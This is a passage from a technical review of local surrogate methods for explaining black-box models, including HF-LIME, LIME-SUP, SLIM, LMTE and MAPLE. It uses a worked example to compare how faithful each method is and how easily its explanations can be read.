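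To remove such dips, they mixed each curve with a straight line, as αg(x) + (1 − α)ωx, and penalised large values of α. For the same patient, α fell to zero for the number of nodes and tumour size, so two of the five curves became straight lines. In data on monoclonal gammopathy, a blood disorder, α for creatinine fell from 0.922 to zero when the penalty was made a hundred times stronger. The user chooses the strength of the penalty, and this choice can determine whether the explanation shows a curve or a line.

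The evidence that SurvNAM follows the forest is mostly visual. Utkin and colleagues plotted the forest's survival curves for six patients next to the surrogate's. They describe the match as close on two datasets and weak on the gammopathy data, but give no error figures or numerical comparison with SurvLIME. They also report the C-index, the share of patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order of survival. SurvNAM's was slightly higher than the forest's on all five datasets (0.687 against 0.676 for breast cancer). The C-index measures accuracy on patients' actual survival rather than fidelity to the forest, and a surrogate with a different C-index must rank some pairs differently from the forest.

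*Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024), a review, criticises SurvNAM for lacking robust fidelity guarantees and for the bias an additive structure may introduce. *SurvBeNIM* (2023) presents a later extension that still learns importance functions with neural networks but no longer adds them up.

### Building curves from hinges

Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) make curves out of straight pieces, and they can also include interactions. The basic piece is a hinge function, which is zero on one side of a point t, called a knot, and a straight slope on the other:

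(x − t)₊ = x − t if x is above t, and 0 otherwise

The mirror image of the hinge (x − t)₊ is (t − x)₊, which slopes below t and is zero above it. A MARS model is a constant plus a weighted sum of hinges or products of hinges.

The fitting procedure starts with the constant. At each step of the forward stage, it tries every observed value of every feature as a possible knot and adds the pair of hinges that most reduces the squared error. This usually produces too many terms, so a backward stage removes those that contribute least. This stage compares models by their mean squared error divided by (1 − C/m)², where m is the number of samples and C is the effective number of parameters.

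That penalty is weak when there are many samples. With 5,000 samples and four parameters counted per term, a term stays in the model if it lowers the squared error by more than about 0.16%. The length of the explanation then depends mainly on the maximum number of terms, which the user sets.

Another setting, the degree, limits how many hinges a term can multiply together. At degree one, the surrogate is additive. At degree two, the forward stage can also multiply new hinges by a term that is already in the model. These are the best fits for the worked example on the original square:

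| Degree | Knots | Best fit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, at u = 0 | −1/6 + 2(u)₊ | 0.481 |
| 1 | Any number | approaches u + u² | 0.487 |
| 2 | One per feature, at 0 | −1/6 + 2(u)₊ + 2uv | 0.994 |

A single hinge nearly reaches the additive limit, and allowing products roughly doubles R². The procedure can find the interaction even though v has no average effect, because multiplying a hinge in u by a hinge in v reduces the error. With 2uv alone, the search could still stall, as a tree's search does.

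Shrestha and colleagues describe MARS models as having continuous derivatives, but a sum of plain hinges has a kink at every knot. The black box has a slope of 1 at the origin, while the one-hinge fit above has a slope of 0 just left of the origin and 2 just right of it.

### Sampling in a ball

Shrestha and colleagues' method, HF-LIME, combines MARS with a way of sampling taken from LEMON, a variant of LIME from 2023. Instead of down-weighting distant samples as LIME does, LEMON and HF-LIME draw their samples close to the input:

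1. Draw a random direction by taking a normally distributed number for each feature and scaling the resulting vector to length one.
2. Draw a distance r with probability proportional to K(r) · rⁿ⁻¹, where K is the distance kernel and n is the number of features. The second factor is there because a ball has more room further from its centre.
3. Move that distance from the input in that direction, and query the black box.

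HF-LIME uses a bell-shaped kernel and cuts off the outermost 0.1% of samples. This is almost the same as drawing each feature from a normal distribution centred on the input, with the kernel width as its standard deviation. HF-LIME's more elaborate procedure therefore matters mainly for other kernels.

HF-LIME's algorithm takes the maximum degree as an input, but Shrestha and colleagues do not report the value they used. Their description allows products of hinges, and one of their results is also some evidence that the degree was two or more. For a neural network trained on diabetes data with nine features, HF-LIME's error in the narrowest neighbourhood was 0.001, compared with 0.015 for LEMON. An additive surrogate could reach an error that low only if the 36 pairs of features hardly interacted there.

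### How much the spline adds

The experiments used five datasets (Wine, Diabetes, Breast Cancer, Credit and Liver), with nine to 32 features each, and three black boxes: a naive Bayes classifier, a random forest of 200 trees, and a neural network with three hidden layers. Each pairing was tested at six kernel widths, for 90 combinations in total. Shrestha and colleagues explained every input in each dataset and measured the RMSE on 50,000 new samples around it, so a surrogate could not get a low error by overfitting the samples used to fit it.

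On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON samples the same way as HF-LIME but fits a linear surrogate, so only the 32% reduction isolates the effect of the spline. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's.

Averaging the published results over datasets and black boxes shows how the gain varies with the kernel width:

| Kernel width | RMSE: LIME | RMSE: LEMON | RMSE: HF-LIME | Average reduction from LEMON to HF-LIME |
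|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.066 | 0.030 | 0.017 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 0.170 | 0.091 | 0.056 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.213 | 0.132 | 0.087 | 37% |
| 1.0 | 0.233 | 0.172 | 0.125 | 28% |
| 0.75√n (LIME's default) | 0.422 | 0.174 | 0.147 | 17% |
| 4.0 | 0.564 | 0.192 | 0.150 | 22% |

The last column averages the percentage reductions of the 15 combinations at each width. In relative terms, the spline helps most where a linear surrogate is already accurate and least at LIME's default width. A full quadratic should show the same pattern for smooth black boxes. However, averaging percentages gives tiny errors as much weight as large ones. Over all 90 combinations, the mean RMSE fell by 27%, from 0.132 to 0.097.

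The gain also depends on the black box, averaging 47% for random forests, 26% for naive Bayes and 23% for neural networks. One likely reason for the larger gain with forests is that their output stops changing beyond the outermost thresholds, and a hinge, unlike a line, can level off in the same way.

LIME's results at large widths are weak evidence about linear surrogates in general. LIME's samples are about as spread out as the training data, and at a width of 4 the weights barely change that spread. If the features are standardised, the test samples are about four times as spread out, so most of them fall where LIME had few or no samples. Its line then extrapolates, often to impossible probabilities, and its RMSE on the Liver data with a neural network reaches 0.908.

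Such wide neighbourhoods are hardly local. For Breast Cancer, with 32 standardised features, samples at the default width would typically be about 24 units from the input, while two real patients are typically about 8 apart. With naive Bayes as the black box, LEMON and HF-LIME both have an RMSE of 0.001 at the default width, compared with 0.263 for LEMON and 0.179 for HF-LIME at a width of 1. The classifier probably returns nearly the same probability for all these distant samples, in which case a constant would fit them just as well.

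Shrestha and colleagues state that HF-LIME had the lowest error throughout, but it tied with LEMON in five combinations and had a higher error in two, both with neural networks. The difference was trivial on Wine at a width of 0.1, where LEMON's RMSE was 0.007 and HF-LIME's was 0.008. On Breast Cancer at the default width, LEMON's RMSE was 0.228 and HF-LIME's was 0.287. Hinges can reproduce any straight line within the neighbourhood, so HF-LIME's higher error on Breast Cancer must come from the fitting. The spline may have overfitted, or the limit on the number of terms may have left out some of the 32 features.

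HF-LIME can fit the model loosely even where it beats LEMON. For the neural network on Credit at the default width, HF-LIME's RMSE was 0.308 and LEMON's was 0.321. The variance of a probability is at most 0.25, so HF-LIME's R² was at most 0.62.

An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Local Fidelity Through Sampling and Modeling Nonlinearity*, reported a 37% reduction relative to LEMON, using only Wine, Diabetes and Breast Cancer. That figure comes from the two methods' average reductions relative to LIME. Averaging over the individual combinations instead, as for the 32% figure, gives 35%, so adding Credit and Liver made little difference.

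### From hinges to feature scores

HF-LIME takes each term's coefficient as that term's contribution, then aggregates the contributions of all terms that involve the same feature or the same interaction. It presents the results in a list like LIME's, without showing the fitted curves. Each number in the list can therefore combine several coefficients, unlike the single linear coefficient LIME gives each feature.

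Suppose the surrogate represents a straight-line effect of u as a pair of hinges, (u)₊ − (−u)₊. The coefficients are 1 and −1, so if aggregating means adding them, u gets a score of zero. A V-shaped effect, (u)₊ + (−u)₊, gets a score of 2, although its average slope is zero. For a pair of hinges with a shared knot, the sum of the coefficients is the change in slope at the knot, so it measures how sharply the curve bends, not how steep it is. Adding absolute values would give both effects a score of 2 without showing their direction.

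The score also depends on where the knots are. On the worked example's square, (u + 1)₊ − 1 is the same straight line, but its score is 1. Similarly, 2uv can be written as a sum of four products of hinges with coefficients of 2, −2, −2 and 2, which add up to zero. A surrogate could therefore capture the interaction perfectly and still give it a score of zero.

A coefficient also counts toward the score when its hinge is inactive. The one-hinge fit, −1/6 + 2(u)₊, is flat around u = −0.5, yet an explanation of that input would give u a score of 2. The slope of the fitted curve at the explained input would be a better score, except at a knot. For a surrogate of degree one, the plots would be better still, because they show the whole model.

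### Is a spline as easy to read as a line?

Shrestha and colleagues write that MARS is about as interpretable as linear regression. They cite Hung and Lee's *BMB-LIME* (2024) for this, but do not test it with readers or report how many terms their surrogates had. They also do not explain why hinges would be easier to read than the quadratic terms they warn about. A curve with three knots has four slopes and three thresholds, while a quadratic effect has two coefficients. But each piece of the curve can be stated plainly, such as "above an income of 900, each extra pound adds the same amount". Utkin and colleagues, who do show curves, concede that a single number per feature is simpler.

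BMB-LIME, the predecessor of HF-LIME, also used MARS as a local surrogate, but with weighted samples. It fits splines to many random resamples of the data and combines them (bagging), and it estimates the uncertainty of each feature's contribution. Hung and Lee report higher fidelity and stability than their baselines, with feature contributions at least 89.1% consistent. HF-LIME's experiments did not include BMB-LIME, so they do not show what ball sampling adds when the surrogate is already a spline.

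Bagging reduces the readability of an additive spline less than that of a tree, because averaging many sets of curves still gives one curve per feature, while averaging many trees no longer gives a small tree. The same plot can also show the spread between the curves as a band. If the model included products of hinges, the reader would also need a surface for each pair of interacting features.

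## LIME-SUP: a tree with a linear model in each leaf

An ordinary tree needs many leaves to approximate a slope, and a linear model misses interactions. A model tree, a decision tree with a small regression model in each leaf, can capture both slopes and interactions. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2018) used model trees as surrogates in *Locally Interpretable Models and Effects based on Supervised Partitioning (LIME-SUP)*. They worked on model risk at the US bank Wells Fargo, where regulation requires model interpretation.

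LIME-SUP fits a single tree to the black box's outputs across a whole dataset, whereas LIME fits a new surrogate for every input. The linear model in each leaf explains the inputs that fall into that leaf. The leaf acts as a supervised neighbourhood, because its borders depend on how the black box's output varies.

### Splitting where two lines fit better than one

LIME-SUP uses the black box's training data instead of artificial samples:

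1. Record the black box's output for every row. For a yes-or-no prediction, this can be the probability or its log-odds.
2. Fit one linear model to all the rows.
3. For each feature and each possible threshold, divide the rows into two groups, fit a linear model to each, and add up the squared errors. Keep the split with the lowest total.
4. Repeat this within each group until the tree reaches a maximum depth, the groups become too small, or the linear models fit well enough.
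5. Prune the splits that barely improve the fit on separate validation data.
6. Refit the model in each leaf with the Lasso, so that it uses fewer features.

Step 3 is slow because every candidate split requires fitting two regressions. Hu and colleagues speed it up by using a statistical test to find the features along which the coefficients seem to change most, then searching thresholds for only those features. They did not use the test alone to choose the split because it sometimes missed the feature that reduced the error most.

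In the worked example, the best first split on the original square is at u = 0:

| Region | Best linear fit | Slopes for u and v |
|---|---|---|
| u above 0 | −1/6 + 2u + v | 2 and 1 |
| u below 0 | −1/6 − v | 0 and −1 |

R² is 45/52, or 0.865, and the RMSE is 0.342. The single linear surrogate averaged these two pairs of slopes to 1 and 0 and had an R² of 0.385. An ordinary tree with four leaves had an R² of only 0.626.

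This search can also find interactions that an ordinary tree would miss, such as 2uv with no other terms. A cut at u = 0 gives v a slope of 1 on one side and −1 on the other, which raises R² from 0 to 0.75. The search would still miss a product of three features, because after one cut the other two features would have average slopes of zero.

The slopes are constant within each leaf. In the worked example, the true slope of v is 2u, which runs from 0 to 2 in the right-hand leaf, but the surrogate gives 1 throughout. Each doubling of the number of leaves divides the remaining squared error by about four, so R² is 0.968 with four leaves and 0.992 with eight. However, eight leaves require 24 coefficients and seven thresholds, while the full quadratic is exact with six coefficients.

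A variant called LIME-SUP-D detects changes in slope directly. It takes the black box's partial derivatives at every row, multiplies each by its feature's standard deviation to put them on a common scale, and fits an ordinary tree to all of them at once. Each leaf holds the average slope for each feature. In the worked example, this variant makes the same split and finds the same slopes.

LIME-SUP-D is much faster when the derivatives are available, but derivatives are of little use for forests and boosted trees, whose outputs are stepwise. Hu and colleagues therefore fitted a neural network to the boosted trees' outputs and differentiated the network. The resulting tree describes the network, which only approximates the boosted trees. They found that the main version of LIME-SUP generally fitted better and was easier to interpret.

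### Clusters that ignore the output

LIME-SUP was a response to K-LIME, a method in a commercial machine-learning platform. Hall, Gill and colleagues (2017) describe K-LIME in *Machine Learning Interpretability with H2O Driverless AI*. It uses k-means clustering to group rows with similar feature values, then fits a linear model to each cluster. It chooses the number of clusters that gives the highest overall R². For any cluster with fewer than 20 rows, it uses a linear model of the whole dataset instead.

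The black box's outputs affect how many clusters there are, but not where their borders run. With two clusters, k-means would cut the worked example's square in half at either u = 0 or v = 0, depending on the random starting point. The cut at u = 0 gives an R² of 0.865, and the cut at v = 0 gives 0.769. If the data had a third feature with the same spread and no effect on the output, k-means could just as easily cut on that feature and leave R² at 0.385.

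Hu and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated data with six independent, normally distributed features and a yes-or-no outcome:

log-odds = −1 + 0.5x₁ + 1.5(x₂ − 1)₊ − 0.5x₃² + 0.5x₄(x₅ + x₆)

The black box was a set of gradient-boosted trees trained on half of 50,000 rows. LIME-SUP used eight leaves and K-LIME used eight clusters, so the two methods differed only in how they formed regions. The table gives R² on test rows for this simulation and two real lending datasets. Its last column shows the best of three versions of K-LIME.

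| Data | LIME-SUP | LIME-SUP-D | Best K-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Personal loans | 0.754 | 0.727 | 0.588 |
| Mortgages | 0.975 | 0.967 | 0.962 |

On the simulated data, a single linear model for all the rows had an R² of about 0.27. The tree split on x₃ near 0, then on x₄, then on x₂, and the slopes in its leaves matched the formula well. The slope of x₁ stayed close to 0.5 in every leaf, while the slope of x₂ was near 0 in half the leaves and near 1.5 in the others. In K-LIME's clusters, only the slopes of x₁ resembled the formula. LIME-SUP also fitted better than K-LIME inside every cluster that K-LIME had chosen.

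The simulation is a hard case for K-LIME, because normally distributed features form no clusters. The formula is also nearly quadratic. A single full quadratic with 28 coefficients would explain about 98% of its variance, while eight linear leaves have 56 coefficients before the Lasso removes any. The simulation therefore doesn't show that a model tree is the best model family for such a function.

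The real data are more informative. The loan data had about 37,000 rows, and the surrogates used 24 of more than 500 features. The mortgage data had a million rows and seven features. LIME-SUP's mean squared error was 40% lower than that of the best K-LIME on the loans and 34% lower on the mortgages, so the relative gain was similar. The gap in R² nearly closes on the mortgages mainly because K-LIME already fits them well.

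Hu and colleagues did not compare LIME-SUP with LIME itself. Their results are good evidence that regions chosen by the output are better than clusters, but they don't show whether a leaf is better than a neighbourhood centred on the input. A high R² is also easier to reach over a whole dataset than in a small region, because capturing the large differences between very different customers raises it. In the mortgage data, the R² within individual leaves ranged from 0.88 to 0.97, which suggests that this effect was small there.

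H2O.ai, the company behind K-LIME, later added LIME-SUP to its platform as an alternative, but kept K-LIME as the default. Its documentation page *MLI for Regular (Non-Time-Series) Experiments* defines the regions as the leaves of a decision tree surrogate between two and five levels deep. If the surrogate is an ordinary decision tree, it splits where the average output changes, which may not be where the slopes change. In the worked example, it would split at about u = 0.43, and linear models fitted on either side would have an R² of 0.781 instead of 0.865.

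### Abrupt changes at a border

In the worked example, the input to explain, u = v = 0, lies on the border between the two leaves. The explanation gives slopes of 2 in u and 1 in v at u = 0.01, but 0 and −1 at u = −0.01, even though the black box's gradient is close to (1, 0) at both points. At v = 1, the surrogate's output also jumps from −7/6 to 5/6 as u rises through zero, while the black box's output stays near 0.

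An input may lie at the edge of its leaf, so the explanation can jump between inputs that are almost identical. In one mortgage tree, delinquent borrowers with credit scores just below and just above 640 fall into different leaves, so two almost identical borrowers can get different reasons for their predicted risk of default. People who receive these explanations could find such jumps hard to accept. LIME avoids them by centring its neighbourhood on the input.

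That tree comes from LIME-SUP's successor, which Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*. They acknowledge that predictions for nearby points in different leaves can differ considerably, and were working on models with gradually varying coefficients to address this. A simpler precaution would be to show the neighbouring leaf's model whenever an input lies close to a threshold. MAPLE makes the change between regions more gradual by using a whole forest to choose the weights.

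### SLIM: curves in the leaves

LIME-SUP's successor, SLIM (Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models), can fit additive curves as well as linear models in its leaves. A tree with linear leaves has to use some of its splits to approximate curves, as LIME-SUP did for x₂ and x₃ in the simulation. If the leaves can fit curves themselves, most of the remaining error comes from interactions, so the splits concentrate on those.

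Hu and colleagues tested this on simulated data with ten features and boosted trees as the black box. When the true formula was additive, pruning removed every split, and the single remaining set of curves had an R² of 0.998. When they added several interactions, a tree with 32 leaves had an R² of 0.992 on test data. Pruning it to 12 leaves lowered the R² only to 0.985 but raised the mean squared error by nearly three quarters.

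Curves add little in the worked example once the tree has split. Two additive leaves have an R² of 0.872, compared with 0.865 for two linear ones. Additive leaves also make the choice of split arbitrary, because cutting at v = 0 is exactly as good as cutting at u = 0. With the cut on v, the curve for u is 2u + u² when v is positive and u² when v is negative. A reader who saw both trees might not realise that they describe the same interaction.

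SLIM works especially well on a dataset of hourly rentals from a bike-sharing scheme, where it needed only three leaves to reach an R² of 0.986. The leaves cover days off, working days below about 16°C, and warmer working days. Rentals peak at commuting times on working days and between 10 am and 4 pm on days off. These differences largely cancel out, so whether it is a working day has hardly any average effect, even though it is one of the black box's three most important features. An additive surrogate would miss this interaction, but SLIM splits on working day first.

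SLIM also explains each split by measuring how much each feature's curve changes between the parent and the two new leaves. For the split on working days, the hour accounted for more than 98% of the change. This makes a tree of curves much easier to read. The tree has three leaves with up to 11 curves each, but most of the curves run parallel from leaf to leaf, so the reader can concentrate on the few that don't.

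The method would be impractical without a faster search. With 100 features and 50 thresholds for each, a single split requires 10,000 regressions, two for each threshold. SLIM sorts each feature's values into bins and calculates the sums used in least squares for each bin once. It can then fit the models for any threshold by adding up the sums on either side, without going through the rows again.

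### LMTE: a model tree around one input

Lahiri and Edakunni (2020), in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, returned to explaining one input at a time. Their method, LMTE (Linear Model Tree based Explanation), finds the input's nearest neighbours in the training data. It then uses them to train a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one learns to produce artificial rows that the other cannot distinguish from real ones. LMTE runs the black box on the artificial rows and fits a small model tree to its predictions.

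The explanation consists of the conditions on the path to the leaf and the leaf's coefficients. In an example with a random forest trained on loan data, the conditions are that the applicant opened more than 3.5 accounts in the past 24 months and has a credit utilisation of at most 81.4. The coefficients rank the other features for applicants who meet these conditions. The reader can also look up the neighbouring leaf, where utilisation is higher and different features matter most. That is useful here because the applicant's utilisation was 78, close to the threshold.

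Lahiri and Edakunni compared three surrogate families on the same LIME samples, explaining a random forest's predictions for 25 inputs per dataset. For the first three datasets, the score is the RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the random forest's outputs (lower is better). For the other four, it is the share of samples on which the surrogate and the random forest predict the same class (higher is better).

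| Dataset | Linear (LIME) | Decision tree (LORE) | Model tree (LMTE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Fire | 0.83 | – | 0.56 |
| Abalone | 0.46 | – | 0.33 |
| Auto MPG | 0.58 | – | 0.40 |
| Hearts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Breast | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Banknote | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Pima | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The model tree raises fidelity (R²) from 0.31 to 0.69 on Forest Fire, from 0.79 to 0.89 on Abalone, and from 0.66 to 0.84 on Auto MPG. On three of the four classification datasets, it only matches the ordinary tree. A decision tree already separates the classes well there, and slopes within a leaf can't improve much on that.

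These gains are probably overstated, because Lahiri and Edakunni scored each surrogate on the same samples they used to fit it. They used 500 samples per input, and a tree with four levels can have 16 leaves, so each leaf's model might be fitted to only about 31 samples. Regularisation in the classification trees would have reduced the overfitting, but not necessarily removed it.

When Lahiri and Edakunni tested each method's surrogate on the other method's samples, the model tree did badly. Always predicting the mean would give a relative RMSE of 1, but the model tree's on LIME's samples was 14.29 on Forest Fire, 1.70 on Abalone and 1.20 on Auto MPG. They blame noise in LIME's samples. Extrapolation is at least as likely a cause, since LIME's samples spread well beyond the 20 neighbours that LMTE starts from, and a linear leaf has no limit on its output, whereas an ordinary tree can't predict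 a value outside the range it was fitted to. LIME's linear surrogate also scored above 1 on two of the three datasets when tested on LMTE's samples.

On three datasets, when each complete method used its own samples, the share of matching predictions was 0.87 to 0.88 for LIME, 0.95 to 0.97 for LMTE and 0.99 for LORE. LORE's score may be higher partly because its samples tend to be easier to separate.

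LMTE's conditions also cover more people than most rules do. On the German credit data, they covered 48% of the rows, compared with 20% for both LORE and Anchors, a method that searches for conditions under which the prediction almost never changes. Their precision was lower, at 0.79 compared with 0.96 for LORE and 0.99 for Anchors. However, precision is measured differently for LMTE because its path does not state a prediction. LMTE's precision is the share of covered rows for which the leaf's model predicts the same class as the black box.

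### Choosing the splits

*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares SLIM with GUIDE, MOB and CTree, three older algorithms that also grow model trees. SLIM tries every feature and threshold when choosing a split. The other three first choose a feature with a statistical test and then look for a threshold, which avoids favouring features with many possible thresholds. All four had linear leaves in the main experiments.

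One experiment used the function x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, which has a smooth interaction much like the one in the worked example. With two leaves, SLIM already had a test R² of 0.963. With about 16 leaves, all four algorithms reached 0.999. The size of SLIM's tree depended heavily on how much a split had to reduce the error. A threshold of 15% gave about two leaves, and one of 5% gave about 16, so a user could get a very short or a very long explanation of the same black box.

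In another experiment, the slope of one feature depended on a yes-or-no feature and on whether a third feature was above its mean. Four linear leaves can describe this exactly. SLIM and GUIDE produced four leaves every time at the 5% setting. MOB and CTree usually split on the feature whose slope was changing instead of the features that changed it, and they produced many more leaves with a worse fit.

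Herbinger and colleagues therefore recommend SLIM or GUIDE when the data contain subgroups, and MOB or CTree for smooth interactions, where MOB and CTree produced more stable and equally faithful trees. For smooth interactions they also suggest considering additive curves with a few two-feature terms instead of trees, because readability falls quickly as the number of regions grows. The experiments all used simulated data with three or four features, so they provide little evidence of how the algorithms perform with dozens.

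### Tests since 2024

Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024), in *GLEAMS*, spread their sample points evenly over the whole range of every feature, then split the space until each leaf's linear model has an R² above 0.95 or too few points remain. Once the tree is built, explaining an input takes no further queries to the model. They also point out that readers can see from the leaf exactly where the explanation applies, which is an advantage over LIME.

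Visani and colleagues measured how well coefficient sizes ranked the features by their effect on the prediction within a leaf, where 1 is a perfect ranking. For a neural network on wine data, GLEAMS scored 0.77 and LIME 0.51. On house prices, GLEAMS scored −0.19 and LIME 0.63, and on Parkinson's disease data, GLEAMS scored 0.01 and LIME 0.26. They attribute GLEAMS's lower scores on the last two datasets to the larger number of features and expect more sample points to help. But evenly spaced points become sparse very quickly as features are added. LIME-SUP and SLIM avoid part of this problem by using real data, which usually fill only a small part of the possible range.

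In the broadest test, *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of approximating a random forest with a readable model. On held-out data, SLIM matched the forest's predictions most closely on 23 of 28 regression datasets. A single linear model beat SLIM on only three, but was among the best three methods on 14. This is much stronger evidence for model trees than the earlier papers provide, because it comes from an independent group and covers many datasets. However, the study tested surrogates for a whole forest and did not measure fidelity around individual inputs.

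In the same study, SLIM's trees looked simpler than they were because the complexity measure counted only their few splits and ignored the coefficients in the leaves. A tree with ten leaves and 20 features can contain 210 coefficients. Mairhöfer and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the single linear model whenever its fidelity is comparable, since one set of coefficients applies to every input. They also warn that a surrogate can reproduce a forest's predictions while relying on different features.

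Other kinds of explanation now also use regions chosen by a tree. *GRANITE* (2026) calculates feature scores separately within each region, which reduces disagreement between methods that would otherwise average over different parts of the data.

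## MAPLE: neighbourhoods chosen by a random forest

Explanations from LIME-SUP's single tree change abruptly at the border of a leaf. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) introduced MAPLE, which replaces the single tree with a random forest. Each tree has its own borders, and a training point gets more weight the more often it shares a leaf with the input being explained.

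MAPLE's surrogate is still a linear model with one coefficient per feature, so it is no more expressive than LIME's. Its neighbourhood is richer, because it can be long in one direction, short in another and lopsided around the input.

The version of the paper that reviewers saw called the method SLIM, but the method is unrelated to the model trees of that name. *MAPLE* by Ahsan, Das and Mukhopadhyay (2026) describes another unrelated method, a classifier built on the Mapper algorithm, which summarises the shape of a dataset as a graph.

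### Weights from shared leaves

MAPLE runs the black box on its training data and fits a forest of K trees to the outputs. In each tree, the input x falls into one leaf. The weight of training point i is

wᵢ(x) = (1/K) · Σ [i is in x's leaf in tree k] / nₖ(x)

where the sum covers the trees, nₖ(x) is the number of training points in x's leaf in tree k, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Every tree therefore hands out the same total weight, 1/K, and divides it equally among the points in the leaf.

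Suppose the forest has two trees. The input's leaf holds four training points in the first tree and two in the second, and one point is in both leaves. That point gets a weight of ½ · (1/4 + 1/2) = 0.375. The other three points in the first leaf get 0.125 each, and the other point in the second leaf gets 0.25. Every other training point gets zero, and the weights add up to 1.

MAPLE then fits a linear model by weighted least squares, choosing the coefficients that minimise

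Σ wᵢ(x) · (f(xᵢ) − β₀ − Σ βⱼxᵢⱼ)²

where the outer sum covers the training points and the inner one covers the features that MAPLE keeps.

The weights come from SILO, a prediction method that Bloniarz, Talwalkar and colleagues introduced in *Supervised Neighborhoods for Distributed Nonparametric Regression* (2016). Local models had usually relied on ordinary distance, which works poorly with many features because irrelevant ones count as much as relevant ones. A forest rarely splits on a feature that has no effect on the output, so two points can differ greatly in that feature and still share most of their leaves. Bloniarz and colleagues proved that SILO's predictions approach the true function as the amount of data grows.

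A forest's own prediction is essentially a weighted average of the training outputs, with weights like these. *Local Linear Forests* (2018) points out that such an average turns a smooth trend into steps. A weighted linear fit can follow the trend, and its slopes provide the explanation.

When an input crosses a border in one of the K trees, at most 1/K of the total weight moves to other points. With 200 trees that is 0.5%, so the explanation usually changes in many small steps. It can still change abruptly if most of the trees have a border in the same place, which happens when the black box's output jumps there.

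MAPLE queries the black box only on the training data, so it avoids artificial inputs, which can describe impossible people or houses. However, whoever wants the explanation must have a suitable dataset.

### Choosing the features

For feature selection, MAPLE uses DStump, a method from Kazemitabar, Amini and colleagues (2017), in *Variable Importance Using Decision Trees*. DStump looks only at the root of each tree, where the first split is made:

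score(j) = sum, over the trees whose root splits on feature j, of the reduction in squared error from that split

MAPLE keeps the d features with the highest scores. The trees' roots are the same for every input, so all the surrogates use the same features and differ only in their coefficients. Kazemitabar and colleagues proved that such rankings find the relevant features under various assumptions about the data.

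This ranking misses a feature that matters only through an interaction, as does the first split of an ordinary tree. In the worked example, where f = u + u² + 2uv, the feature v scores about zero. With only two features, MAPLE might keep v anyway, but among 50 irrelevant features v would rank no higher than the rest, so including it could mean including most of them.

Plumb and colleagues chose the value of d that predicts best on validation data, which can make the explanation long. On the Communities dataset, MAPLE kept about 54 of the 103 features. One of the paper's reviewers suggested choosing d by the quality of the explanations instead, which seems sensible when MAPLE is explaining another model.

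### The worked example

The neighbourhood's shape can make the slopes more or less accurate, depending on where the input lies. Suppose every tree in the forest has only four leaves, with cuts close to u = 0.43 and v = 0, as in the best-fitting small tree for f. For an input at u = 0.7 and v = 0.5, the neighbourhood is the rectangle where u is above 0.43 and v is above 0. The linear fit there has slopes of 3.43 for u and 1.43 for v, close to the black box's true slopes of 3.4 and 1.4.

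The fit is worse at the origin. The trees vary randomly in whether they cut v slightly above or slightly below zero, so about half of them group the origin with the positive values of v and half with the negative ones. Together, they spread the weight evenly over all values of v and over values of u from −1 to 0.43. The linear fit then has slopes of 0.43 and −0.57, although the true slopes are 1 and 0. Its R² within this neighbourhood is 0.36, slightly below the 0.385 of a linear surrogate on the whole square.

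Deeper trees would shrink the neighbourhood and bring the slopes closer to their true values. But as the example shows, using the output to choose the region can leave the input near the region's edge, and the slopes then describe the middle of the region instead. LIME avoids this when its samples are centred on the input.

### Testing an explanation at nearby points

You can learn very little about a surrogate's slopes from its output at the explained input, because adjusting the intercept can make any linear model match one output. At the origin, the worked example's black box returns 0, and so do the surrogates 0, u and 100u − 50v.

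Plumb and colleagues therefore test each surrogate at other points close to the input:

error = average of (gₓ(x′) − f(x′))² over inputs x and random points x′ near each x

where gₓ is the surrogate fitted for x. At u = v = 0.1, the black box returns 0.13, while the three surrogates return 0, 0.1 and 5, so the test separates them immediately. Plumb and colleagues call this a causal metric, since it changes the input and observes the response. The causes in question are those of the model's output and not of anything in the world.

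"Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations" compares MAPLE with LIME on eight public datasets, using a support vector regressor (a smooth non-linear model) as the black box. On Housing, MAPLE's error was 0.206 and LIME's was 0.366. MAPLE had the lower error on seven of the eight datasets, and the difference on the eighth, Crimes, was not significant.

The result depends on how far the test points are from the point being explained. With a larger test radius, LIME had the lower error on the three datasets with the most features. Random changes of the same size move a point five times as far with 100 features as with four, so these test points probably lay well outside the data. Real features also tend to vary together, so a surrogate fitted to real data has little information about the effect of changing one alone. LIME's artificial samples vary each feature separately, which makes it better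 suited to explaining how the model responds to unusual combinations of values, though users may not need to know this.

The reviewers also noted that Plumb and colleagues did not test SILO at nearby points, so the results don't show whether selecting features improves the explanations. Plumb and colleagues replied that SILO would have used many more features, making the comparison uneven. The reviewers also pointed out that the largest dataset had only 2,214 rows.

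### Zero slopes next to a jump

Suppose a black box returns 1 when u is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the input is u = 0.1. Nearly every tree splits at u = 0 and then has nothing else to split on, since the output is constant on each side. The neighbourhood therefore consists of the points with u above zero, where the output is always 1, so the slope is 0. A reader would conclude that u has no effect, although lowering it by 0.2 would change the output from 1 to 0.

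A neighbourhood based on distance has the opposite problem. With samples spread evenly from −1 to 1, the best linear fit is 0.5 + 0.75u. The slope shows that u matters, but the line replaces a sudden jump with a gradual rise and gives 0.575 at the input, where the black box returns 1.

MAPLE's weights contain the information needed to notice the jump. Plumb and colleagues move the input along one feature and, at each position, plot where the heavily weighted training points lie on that feature. Three patterns are easy to tell apart:

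- If the feature has a smooth effect, the points move gradually along with the input.
- If the feature has no effect, they cover its whole range wherever the input is.
- If the output jumps, they stay on one side until the input reaches the jump, then switch to the other side.

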